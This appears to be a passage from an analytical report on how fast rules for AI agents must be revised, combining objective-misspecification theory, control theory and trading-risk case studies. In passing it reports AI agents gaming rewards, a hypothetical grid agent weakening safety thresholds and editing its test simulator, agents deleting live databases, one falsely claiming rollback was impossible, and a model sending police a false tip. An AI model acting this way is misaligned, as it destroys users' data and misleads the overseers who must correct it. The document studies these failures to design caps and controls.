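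These results describe the worst case, and most company rules are much easier to check. Modern solvers often handle formulas with thousands of variables, and Agent-C already runs a solver on every tool call. In 2005, Kathi Fisler and colleagues built a program that compares two versions of an access policy and summarises how their decisions differ. An organisation that keeps its rules simple and stops agents from changing permissions can usually get an answer.

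Another option is to test a new rule on recorded actions. FORGE could apply the rule to all 10 million tool calls from Cursor's week-long browser project in about seven minutes and list those whose verdict changed. The list would cover only what agents have already done, and agents would have acted differently after a block. But it would quickly show whether the rule stops a large share of the work.

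None of this helps much with a standard that a model judge applies, because there is no formula to compare. People have to test the old and new wordings on a set of cases instead. For both kinds of rule, the comparison shows only how the new version differs from the old one. It can't show whether the airline ought to pay the business-class passenger, because that depends on the required policy, which no program has.

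### Corrections that spread too fast

Releasing a rule quickly shortens the delay, but it also sends any mistake in the new version to everyone at once. This happened on 19 July 2024 with an update from CrowdStrike, a security company. Its software protects Windows computers and receives frequent small updates that describe new methods of attack. The update that day contained a pattern with 21 fields to compare, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the last field, so the software had never needed to read it. CrowdStrike's checking program passed the update because it was also written for 21 values. Customers' machines crashed when they tried to read the missing value.

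CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft's estimate, it had affected 8.5 million computers. Many crashed each time they started, before they could receive the corrected file, so people had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

Similarly, Cloudflare sent its file of traits to the whole network every few minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly. The file came from Cloudflare's own systems, and the company has since decided to check such files as strictly as customer input.

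The November outage also had a less visible effect that is closer to the situation agents face. The faulty file didn't crash an older version of Cloudflare's software, but it made the software give every request a bot score of zero. Customers' rules for blocking bots were sound, but they relied on these wrong scores and so blocked large numbers of real visitors too. Most customers also couldn't log in to the control panel to change their settings, because the login page depended on a service that had failed.

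Less than three weeks later, on 5 December 2025, Cloudflare had another outage. Engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They considered the main change risky and released it gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they switched the tool off. They made this smaller change through a configuration system that reached every server within seconds. It exposed an old bug, and for about 25 minutes requests failed for customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

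### Staged release and what it costs

To avoid such accidents, companies release new versions in stages. They give a new version to a small share of machines, watch for trouble and then extend it to more machines. If errors rise, a program restores the old version. Cloudflare has since built a system called Snapstone that does this for configuration changes by default. Its engineers could release configuration in stages before, but it took each team considerable effort, and they didn't do it consistently.

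Releasing a correction in stages leaves the old rule in force for longer. Suppose a company applies a correction to 1% of its agents for the first hour, 10% for the second, 50% for the third, and all of them after that. The old rule covers 99%, 90% and 50% of agents in those three hours, which is equivalent to leaving it in force everywhere for about 2.4 hours. If people took three days to notice, trace and rewrite the rule, staging adds about 3% to the harm.

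Whether staging is worthwhile depends on how much harm the old rule and a faulty correction could each do. Suppose one correction in 20 is faulty, an hour is enough to detect and withdraw it, and the first stage catches the fault. Releasing to everyone at once then risks, on average, a twentieth of an hour of the new fault's harm. Staging almost eliminates that risk but adds 2.4 hours of the old fault's harm. It is therefore better if a faulty correction would do more than about 48 times as much harm per hour as the old rule. A crash that takes down every customer easily exceeds that threshold if the old rule is merely refusing some refunds, but may not if the old rule is letting attackers empty accounts.

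Companies can sometimes avoid the choice by stopping the activity while they revise the rule. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that after Anthropic discovered the false tip, it shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. The company also turned off live internet access for all internal testing. This gave it time to revise the rules without further exposure, but tests that needed the internet had to wait. Switching something off also needs care, as the second Cloudflare outage showed.

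An hour of staging is good at catching crashes and needless refusals, which soon become obvious, but poor at catching a correction that allows too much. If Cursor's whole browser fleet takes 16 actions a second, 1% of it would take 576 in an hour. By the rule of three, 576 actions without harm would show only that the chance of harm per action is probably below about 1 in 190. If the new rule wrongly allowed one action in 100,000, the first stage would have less than a 1% chance of including such an action, and somebody would still have to recognise it as harmful. Replaying recorded actions is more useful for this kind of error, since it covers millions of actions without putting anyone at risk.

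### Where people still set the pace

By 2026 AI had sped up parts of every step, but people can then become the bottleneck, as they did at Anthropic. The company trains its models on practice tasks called reinforcement learning environments, which score the model's work automatically. If the scoring rule is faulty, the model can earn a high score by cheating. According to Anthropic, automated monitors reviewed all of these environments before and during training, but a person had to judge each one flagged. By spring 2026, faults were appearing faster than people could filter them out or fix them.

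In April, the company stopped all changes to these environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the system, set a common specification for how environments award scores, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before anyone used it again. During this time it flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

The reviewers also made mistakes. They sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm, so the faulty environment stayed in use longer. A model might well have judged those cases better. A reasonable next step would be to let a model decide the routine cases, especially where a wrong decision is easy to reverse, and have people check a sample of its decisions.

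People can't hand some decisions to a model in the same way, because those decisions settle what the policy is. A model can propose that the airline meant to compensate business-class passengers and list the evidence from the rest of the document, but only someone with authority at the airline can make that the policy. The decision might take a minute with the seven changed cases on one page. Finding the right person and getting the legal and finance departments to agree could take far longer, and published accounts of incidents rarely include that time. People with similar authority have to decide whether to stop the agents in the meantime and how much risk to accept from a quick release, since both choices weigh one group's losses against another's.

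These people also need enough time to decide. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, so reviewers will presumably have to look at each warning more carefully. The queue will get longer unless the monitors raise fewer false alarms.

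## How often the rules must be revised

How quickly people have to correct a rule depends on what happens while it stays wrong. The number of harmful actions that get through is roughly *r* × *g* × *D*: the rate of action, the share wrongly allowed and the revision delay. Multiplying by *h*, the mean harm each one does, gives a rough estimate of the damage:

expected harm before correction = *r* × *g* × *h* × *D*

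The formula is only an illustration, because real rates vary from hour to hour.

Suppose a fleet takes 100 actions a second, the rule wrongly allows one in 100,000, and the delay is 12 hours. About 43 harmful actions get through, and if each is a mistaken payment of $150, the loss is about $6,500. A faster monitor would change neither figure. If the organisation will accept no more than ten such payments, the delay can be at most 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours.

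The same arithmetic shows how often it is worth checking for faults. If people check at regular intervals and a fault can begin at any time, it goes unchecked for half an interval on average. The table adds that delay to a 12-hour repair.

| How often people search | Average delay | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 96 hours | 346 |
| Daily | 24 hours | 86 |
| Hourly | 12.5 hours | 45 |
| Continuously | 12 hours | 43 |

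Moving from weekly to daily searches prevents three-quarters of the harm, but searching more than once an hour prevents almost no further harm unless the repair also gets faster. The table is also based on the optimistic assumption that every search finds the fault.

A bigger weakness of the formula is that it treats *g* as fixed. An agent working towards a target may drift into the gap, because it often loses least by sacrificing what the rules fail to protect. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent maintains the software for an energy grid and its score depends partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator that tests its code. The share of harmful actions rises although nobody has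 changed the rules.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents break ethical, legal or safety constraints to reach a performance target. Each of its 40 scenarios has two versions of the instructions. One orders the agent to reach the target. The other only states the target as an ideal, so an agent that breaks a constraint to reach it has chosen to do so itself.

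### When an objective leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) build on the argument about incomplete contracts to model what happens when an agent keeps optimizing an incomplete objective. A person cares about *L* attributes of the world. In their example, a company that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person gives the agent an objective that names only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Because resources are limited, the agent can eventually raise one attribute only by lowering another.

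If the agent's changes eventually settle, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above that value, the agent could trade some of it for a little more of something in the objective, so its changes would not have settled.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies this result to an economy run by an AI whose objective covers only some of the goods people consume. The AI stops providing the others, which might include fresh water or oxygen. If producing the covered goods without the others takes a technology that doesn't exist yet, the loss begins only when that technology arrives. An objective can therefore work well for years because two things happen to go together, then fail once an agent finds a way to separate them.

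An attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which any fixed, incomplete objective leads to an arbitrarily bad result, meaning that whatever level of utility someone names, the agent eventually pushes the person below it. There are two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good lie within a bounded region. Pushing any attribute far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.
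- The missing attributes can fall far enough before they reach their minimum.

The reason is that the agent can keep increasing one attribute, either without limit or by ever smaller amounts, only by reducing another, and the trade gets worse as it continues. A company might gladly give up one of its ten backups to save $100 a month, but not its last one. An agent told only to cut storage costs would make both trades. If each backup were worth the same no matter how many were left, and each saving were worth the same too, the trade would never get worse and the theorem wouldn't apply, but few things people care about have such constant value.

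The theorem holds for every method of optimisation and every choice of which attributes to include, as long as at least one is left out, so better engineering of the agent doesn't avoid the problem. In terms of risk rules, the agent can't sacrifice an attribute that a rule fully protects, and the specification gap contains the ways it can sacrifice the rest.

### A worked example

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the person's utility is the sum of four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7. The agent's objective is to raise revenue and engagement equally, and no attribute can fall below zero. The table shows what happens if revenue and engagement each rise by 0.1 a second.

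| Seconds | First two, each | Last two, each | Agent's objective | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 20 | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 60 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 60.7 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Pursuing the incomplete objective helps the person for 40 seconds, then starts to harm them. By 60 seconds the harm has cancelled the whole gain, so a revision has to come before then to leave the person better off. If the agent works ten times as fast, the limit is 6 seconds.

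The agent's own score never stops rising, so it gives no warning. The person's utility doesn't give much either. At 50 seconds it is only half a point below its peak, ten seconds later the gain is gone, and less than a second after that utility reaches its lowest point. Anyone who waits for a clear drop before acting has very little time left. (The loss stops at 14.1 because no attribute can go below zero. An arbitrarily bad result needs one that can fall much further.)

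### Speed multiplied by the interval between revisions

Revising the objective can turn this into steady improvement. To say which attributes the objective should name, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute:

sensitivity of *i* = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The numerator is how much utility rises when attribute *i* rises slightly, and the denominator is how much of the limited resource that rise uses. In the example, the sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. At the start it is 0.5 for the first two attributes and about 0.07 for the others, so the objective includes the right ones. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal. Past that point the objective is out of date because the attributes it leaves out have higher sensitivities than the ones it includes.

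They prove that if the objective names the *J* most sensitive attributes and the agent wastes nothing, then close enough to the current state every gain in the objective is also a gain for the person. Call the radius of that safe neighbourhood ρ. An agent that changes the world at a speed of at most *v* can't leave it before the next revision if

*v* × interval between revisions < ρ

An agent that works ten times as fast therefore needs revisions ten times as often.

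Revisions also have to come more often as the state improves. If the agent starts from (4, 4, 5.8, 5.8) in the example, the person has 18 seconds instead of 60 before the gain disappears. From (4.9, 4.9, 5.1, 5.1), the person has two seconds. When the attributes matter almost equally, a small change is enough to make a different one the most important. Someone who has nearly reached the best state should probably stop the agent, because there is little left to gain and pursuing the same objective would still reduce utility to 14.1.

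The time limit disappears if the agent must leave unchanged every attribute its objective doesn't name. Any rise in the objective is then a real gain, however fast the agent acts. In the example, freezing diversity and well-being would leave the agent nothing to trade, because the starting state already uses all the resources. But the person could name one scarce attribute and one plentiful one, say revenue and diversity, and freeze the others. The agent would move those two to 5 each and stop, because their sum can't go higher. A second objective naming engagement and well-being, whether given a minute or a month later, would then bring utility to 20.

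Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this step leads to the best possible state. They also acknowledge that it is hard to keep an agent from changing a large set of unlisted attributes. Still, an organisation that can hold even some of them fixed has more time to revise the rules for the rest.

### What the guarantee assumes

An agent that wastes nothing depletes a missing attribute only as much as it must to make a gain in its objective. Without the assumption that agents waste nothing, an agent could destroy a huge amount of something valuable for a trivial gain, and the only safe choice in the model would be to switch it off before it does anything. PocketOS's agent, which deleted a live database to get past an unrelated problem, was wasteful in this sense.

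The model also assumes that the person sees the whole state of the world at every revision and knows how much each attribute matters. Neither is realistic. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police, and people often haven't decided what they want in a case until it comes up. The model assumes, too, that the person changes the objective instantly. In the example, if someone looks at the state after 30 seconds and takes another 35 to change the objective, the gain is already lost. A safe interval therefore has to include the time the revision takes.

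Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume a single person with settled preferences and an agent that does not stop that person from changing its objective. They leave uncertain preferences, limited rationality and disagreement between people to later work.

It is less clear that today's agents push on one objective without limit. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers usually train a model for a limited time and then freeze it, so it isn't explicitly maximising anything while in use. They consider it an open question whether it might still behave as if it were. For current agents, the prediction of unlimited loss is therefore less well supported than the relationship between speed and interval, which requires only that an agent keeps moving the world in the same direction.

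The model also doesn't include an estimate of how large the safe neighbourhood is for a real airline or cloud host. An organisation can use it to work out how much more often to revise its rules when its agents speed up, but not how often to revise them in the first place.

### Getting the objective right at the start

A better first objective would reduce the need for revision. Marklund and colleagues calculated how much information about people's preferences a safe one must contain if a highly capable agent is to pursue it and nobody will ever change it. Their lower limit is:

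bits needed ≥ (1/*p*) × KL(*V* ‖ *q*)

Performance runs from 0 to 1. *V* is the lowest acceptable level, and *q* is roughly the level a very capable agent would reach with an arbitrary objective. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as *q* falls towards zero. *p* is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome specified in advance. It is tiny because a designer can't know beforehand which outcomes will be possible. The objective has to rank a great many alternatives correctly so that a safe one is always available.

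Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount of information needed is prohibitive, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes. That figure depends heavily on the inputs. With *V* at 0.5, *q* at 0.01 and *p* at one in a billion, the formula gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. They get the larger figure by supposing that specifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes. Their basic theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows similar outcomes to share a value, and they argue that the total would remain very large. The result shows how a fixed objective could fail, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much information a real one needs.

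Marklund and colleagues' case for revision is easier to accept. People can usually change the objective to rule out a failure once someone has identified it, but there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. Updating the objective while the agent works would let people respond to what it does and let the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open whether this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

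### An experiment with four rounds of revision

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated revision on a small language model. They trained it to write answers that scored well with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They used a much larger reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true ones. In each of four rounds, they used the larger model to compare the language model's latest answers, retrained the smaller reward model on the results, and then trained the language model again.

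After one round, prolonged training on the imperfect objective drove the language model's true score below zero. By the fourth round this collapse no longer happened, as long as Wolf and colleagues restarted the model from its original state each time. Keeping the comparisons from every earlier round worked better than using only the latest ones. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small difference between the objective and the true score remained.

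When the researchers instead continued from the model that had already over-optimised, correcting the objective didn't raise its average true score above zero in the third or fourth round. An organisation that corrects a rule may likewise have to undo some of what its agents learned or built under the old one. The experiment is modest evidence about agents, though, because it involved written answers rather than actions and the simulated people never changed their minds.

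### How much information a correction must carry

Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping systems such as aircraft steady, provides another lower limit. If an error grows by itself, whoever corrects it needs information about it at a certain minimum rate. This result is the data-rate theorem. Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2016), in *The value of timing information in event-triggered control*, give it for an error that grows in proportion to e^(*At*) when left alone:

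*R* ≥ *A* / ln 2 bits per unit of time

Suppose the error lies somewhere within a known range. After a time *t*, that range would grow to e^(*At*) times its width. Each bit the controller receives can halve the range, so *Rt* bits can shrink it by a factor of 2^(*Rt*). To keep the range from widening, 2^(*Rt*) must be at least e^(*At*), which gives the formula. The controller therefore needs at least one bit each time the error would double.

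If several errors grow independently, the requirements add up. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg write in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels* that the controller of a system that changes in steps needs more bits per step than the sum of log₂|η| over the system's unstable parts, where η is the factor by which each part grows in a step.

A controller can come close to the limit even with random disturbances. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) showed that one bit per step is enough if the error grows less than twofold per step. Most of the bits in the scheme tell the controller which way to push. The scheme occasionally uses one to check whether the error has left the expected range, and if it has, searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the error. Similarly, people who revise rules could sensibly set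 aside some time to check for problems outside the usual categories.

### How far the comparison with control theory holds

Many faults in rules don't grow. If an airline wrongly refuses one delayed customer in a hundred, the total harm rises steadily but the fault stays the same size. In such cases *A* is zero and the theorem sets no requirement, so the formula at the start of this section is the better guide. The theorem applies when errors compound, for example when agents copy a mistake from one another's code or attackers tell each other about a loophole.

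Even then, the comparison is loose. The basic theorem applies to linear systems, in which doubling the error doubles its effect, and a company full of agents is unlikely to be linear. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that similar methods can hold a linear system's state near a point or keep it within a region, but that these are fundamentally different problems in nonlinear systems. The controller also has a definite target state and an accurate model of how the system responds, while people revising a rule may have neither.

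A related law holds that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as the system has in its behaviour. *The CASE Framework* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from it, that unaided human oversight of agents "fails mathematically, not managerially". That would follow only if every difference in behaviour needed a different response. Most differences between agents' actions don't matter to anyone, and a cap on payments can block a payment of $10,000 and one of $10 million in the same way.

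The rate at which people process information limits how many growing errors one person can keep up with. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts that rate at about 10 bits a second, with estimates for particular tasks from about 5 to 50. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure contested and favors an estimate of tens of bits a second. At 10 bits a second, one person could in theory keep up with 50 independent errors that each doubled every five seconds, roughly the time a coding agent takes for one step. A thousand such errors would require 200 bits a second, far more than one person can process on any of these estimates.

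But few corrections come close to that limit. Zheng and Meister put English text at about one bit per character, so a 100-character sentence that fixes a compensation clause carries about 100 bits, and a fast typist could enter it in ten seconds. If the revision still takes three days, nearly all of that time is delay. An error that doubled every hour would have time to double 72 times, so it would hit some other limit long before the correction arrived.

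Khojasteh and colleagues show how delay changes the requirement when a sensor sends a message only once the error reaches a set size. If messages arrive quickly, their timing is informative, because silence means that the error is still small. The sensor can then send fewer bits than the theorem's minimum. Once the delay is as long as the error takes to double, this advantage is gone, and with longer delays the sensor has to send more than the minimum. Organisations that rely on alerts instead of scheduled reviews hope for the same advantage. But the sensor in the model measures the error perfectly. A monitor that enforces a faulty rule stays silent when the rule permits something harmful, so its silence doesn't show that the error is small.

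## Limiting the harm done while a rule is wrong

Revising a rule can take days, and a monitor does not warn of faults in the rule it enforces. Until the rule is fixed, an organisation needs controls that work even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. It can cap how fast an agent works or how much it spends, restrict what the agent can access, stop it automatically, delay the effects of its actions, or keep it in an isolated environment.

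Financial trading has the longest record of such controls. For decades, trading programs have acted at machine speed under limits set by people, and regulators have published detailed accounts of what happened when those limits failed.

### A ceiling on the loss

The earlier estimate of harm depended partly on the share of actions that a rule wrongly allows. Nobody knows that share in advance, but it can't exceed 100%. Capping the other quantities therefore gives a ceiling that holds however bad the rule is:

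loss ≤ most actions per hour × most loss per action × hours until a stop

Suppose an airline lets its agent make at most 30 compensation payments an hour, each of at most $150. Even if every payment is a mistake, the airline loses no more than $4,500 an hour. If the airline also caps the total at $20,000 a day, it can lose no more than that in a day, even if nobody notices the fault.

The cap also stops some valid payments. Suppose customers are owed 20 payments an hour on average, and their claims arrive independently. Demand will exceed the cap of 30 by chance in about 1.3% of hours, or about ten hours a month. It would exceed a cap of 40 about once in four and a half years, and the higher cap would raise the maximum loss only to $6,000 an hour. A cap set well above normal use therefore blocks very few valid payments on ordinary days.

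But claims often arrive together. A snowstorm can delay every flight at once, and the cap, which applies whether or not the rule is faulty, would then hold back money from people who are owed it.

| Control | What it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on rate | Actions per hour | Work queues at busy times |
| Cap on spending | Total money lost | Valid payments stop at the cap |
| Restricted access | The systems an action can affect, and so the largest single loss | A person has to do some tasks |
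| Automatic halt | How long the harm continues | All work stops, sometimes for a false alarm |
| Delayed or reversible execution | How much of the harm becomes permanent | Waiting, and storage for copies |
| Isolated environment | Effects on anything outside | The agent can't do work that needs outside systems |

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, lost over $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The American securities regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), describes how it happened.

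Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. When staff installed new code in late July, a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched that function on. The function relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the eighth server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

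Knight limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but this control didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, and had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but no automatic control enforced it. The firm ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. At the average pace at which these positions grew, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, stopping there would have limited the loss to roughly $140,000.

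Instead, Knight relied on people to watch a screen that showed positions but not limits, raised no alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. An internal system had also sent 97 emails mentioning the old function before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Engineers then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. The trading cost about $10 million a minute on average. If they had disconnected the router first, they would have lost a day's business through that system, but they could have taken all day to find the fault.

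### What the market access rule requires

American law already required brokers to have such limits under the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010. Under *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates and orders whose price or size is outside set limits, either individually or over a short period. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

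These requirements cover the limits per action, per period and in total that agents also need, but the rule doesn't specify any figures. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), choosing a threshold takes "reasonable business judgment", and a broker should be able to show why it chose a figure and how it checks that the figure is still appropriate. This flexibility makes sense because brokers differ greatly in size, but it leaves each firm with the hardest decision, which is where to set the limits.

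Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. They already had a reason to look further, because in October 2011 a trading desk had used leftover test data to generate real quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed the system involved but didn't ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

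### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Knight's main failure was that nothing enforced its limit. At Citigroup in London ten years later, software enforced many limits exactly as written, but people had set them badly.

On 2 May 2022 a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains that the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that should have displayed the order's value. Because a data feed was down, the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

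A pop-up window listed 711 warnings but showed only 18 at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader dismissed the other 646 with one click, without scrolling through them.

| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Order entered | None | $444bn |
| Hard blocks on single shares | $248bn | $196bn |
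| Rejections for missing data or closed markets | $7bn | $189bn |
| Suspensions during trading | $163bn | $26bn |
| Cancellation by the trader | $24.6bn | $1.4bn, already sold |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order. Most of the suspensions came from a cap on the rate of order messages, which needs no information about whether a trade is a mistake. The trader had also chosen an algorithm that spread the sale over the day, so when the trader noticed the error 14 minutes later, the bank had sold only a small part of the order, though this was still 24 times the intended amount. European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

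The hard block on an order for any one company's shares was $2 billion, 34 times the value of the whole order the trader had intended. There was no hard block on the total value of a group of orders. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the bank had not extended it to this desk in London. The New York limit, which was $4 billion in 2022, would have cancelled the entire order. A limit this loose prevents only enormous errors, and would have let through a mistaken order for $3.9 billion. But enormous errors do the most damage, and a loose limit rarely interferes with legitimate trading.

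Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 15% from where it stood when the order arrived. The threshold had been 5% until March 2020, when staff raised it because the pandemic had made prices more volatile. Nobody reviewed it for the next 26 months. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has found firms without procedures to ensure that temporary changes to thresholds are reversed. A simple remedy would be to give each temporary change an expiry date, after which the old value returns unless somebody renews the change.

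People watching the trading added little protection. One team didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The bank corrected the limits quickly once it knew about the problem. It cut the hard block on a single share to $250 million after three days, returned the price threshold to 5% after four, and added a $4 billion block on the total after 11. Changing a number is usually easier than rewriting a policy, but somebody has to notice that the number is wrong. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls since 2018. The two regulators fined it nearly £62 million.

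### Halting a whole market

One firm's limits can't stop thousands of firms from selling at once. American exchanges therefore have market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all share trading after a large enough fall in a share index. The exchanges have changed the thresholds several times, as the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes.

| Year | Falls that halted trading | Background to the change |
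|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow Jones index (12% and 19%) | The Dow had fallen 22.6% in one day in 1987 |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points (5.4% and 8.5%) | The Dow had risen, so a fixed number of points was a smaller fall |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | Trading had halted in 1997 after a fall of only 4.5% |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the broader S&P 500 index | The Dow had fallen about 9% in 2010 without a halt |

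The 1988 thresholds became much stricter, although their wording stayed the same, because the index they applied to had grown. A dollar cap on an agent can become stricter in the same way when the business expands.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m.

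According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, in June 2010 the agency approved a trial of five-minute trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved sharply. It approved the new market-wide thresholds on 31 May 2012, almost 25 months after the crash, along with price bands that exchanges were to introduce from April 2013. The regulator therefore put a partial safeguard in place within weeks, while the full revision took years.

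A price band prevents a share from trading too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. The permitted distance starts at 5% and depends on the share's price. If the price doesn't move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Under the earlier rule, trading paused only after a trade had crossed the threshold, so a single mistaken trade could halt trading in a share. A band blocks the mistaken trade and lets other trading continue, so it interrupts much less useful trading.

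### Whether halts calm markets

The market first reached the 2012 thresholds in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, once within about a second of the opening, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. The stock exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 securities. At the main futures exchange, staff halted trading manually after hearing about the stock halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

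Critics argue that a trading halt can cause the fall it is meant to interrupt, because investors rush to sell before they are locked in. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which volatility rises sharply near the threshold, making a halt more likely, and the paper's market data support the model's predictions. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines nine halts in six countries during March 2020. It found that price movements accelerated before the limit, but that most of the events showed lower trading volume and greater stability.

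The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% without reaching 7%, and on 16 March it fell 12.18% without reaching 13%. Research by WFE, the exchanges' industry body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports higher volatility immediately after trading resumed, but concludes that the halts helped to stabilise markets.

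The evidence is inconclusive. Two near misses are a weak test, because a magnet effect would make a halt more likely but not certain, and exchanges had an interest in defending their own rules. The evidence on the other side is also weak, because selling tends to accelerate in any panic, with or without a threshold. The halts of March 2020 probably did more good than harm, but there were only four in the United States. MIT Sloan quotes Chen asking whether the market needed so many pauses during "a major fundamental shock". Like the airline's cap in a snowstorm, the circuit breakers interrupted activity that had a genuine cause.

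Agents might also create a magnet effect. If customers learn that an agent's daily refund budget is nearly gone, they may hurry to claim what is left. Keeping the remaining budget private would reduce this risk.

A bigger difference between markets and agents is how they can restart. A market can reopen automatically after 15 minutes because traders have had time to think. An agent with a faulty rule will behave the same way after a pause, so someone should find the cause before restarting it.

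### Caps, rollback and shutdown for agents

The evidence on AI agents is much thinner than the record from trading. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes trials from 2025 in which Claude ran a small vending business. In Anthropic's offices, it sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. A rule that identified every bad bargain would be hard to write. But if the operator gives such an agent a prepaid balance and no credit, it can't lose more than the balance and the stock, even if customers talk it into bad deals.

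Caps also have to cover all of an organisation's agents together. If each of 1,000 agents may spend $5,000 an hour, the organisation can lose $5 million an hour even if every agent stays within its limit.

Rollback works well when someone has prepared for it. Caper, for example, prevented most of the harm from deceptive tools by restoring a saved copy whenever a model rejected a command's effects. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a coding platform, deleted a customer's live database and wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried it anyway and recovered the data. People should therefore test recovery before they need it, rather than rely on an agent's account of what can be undone.

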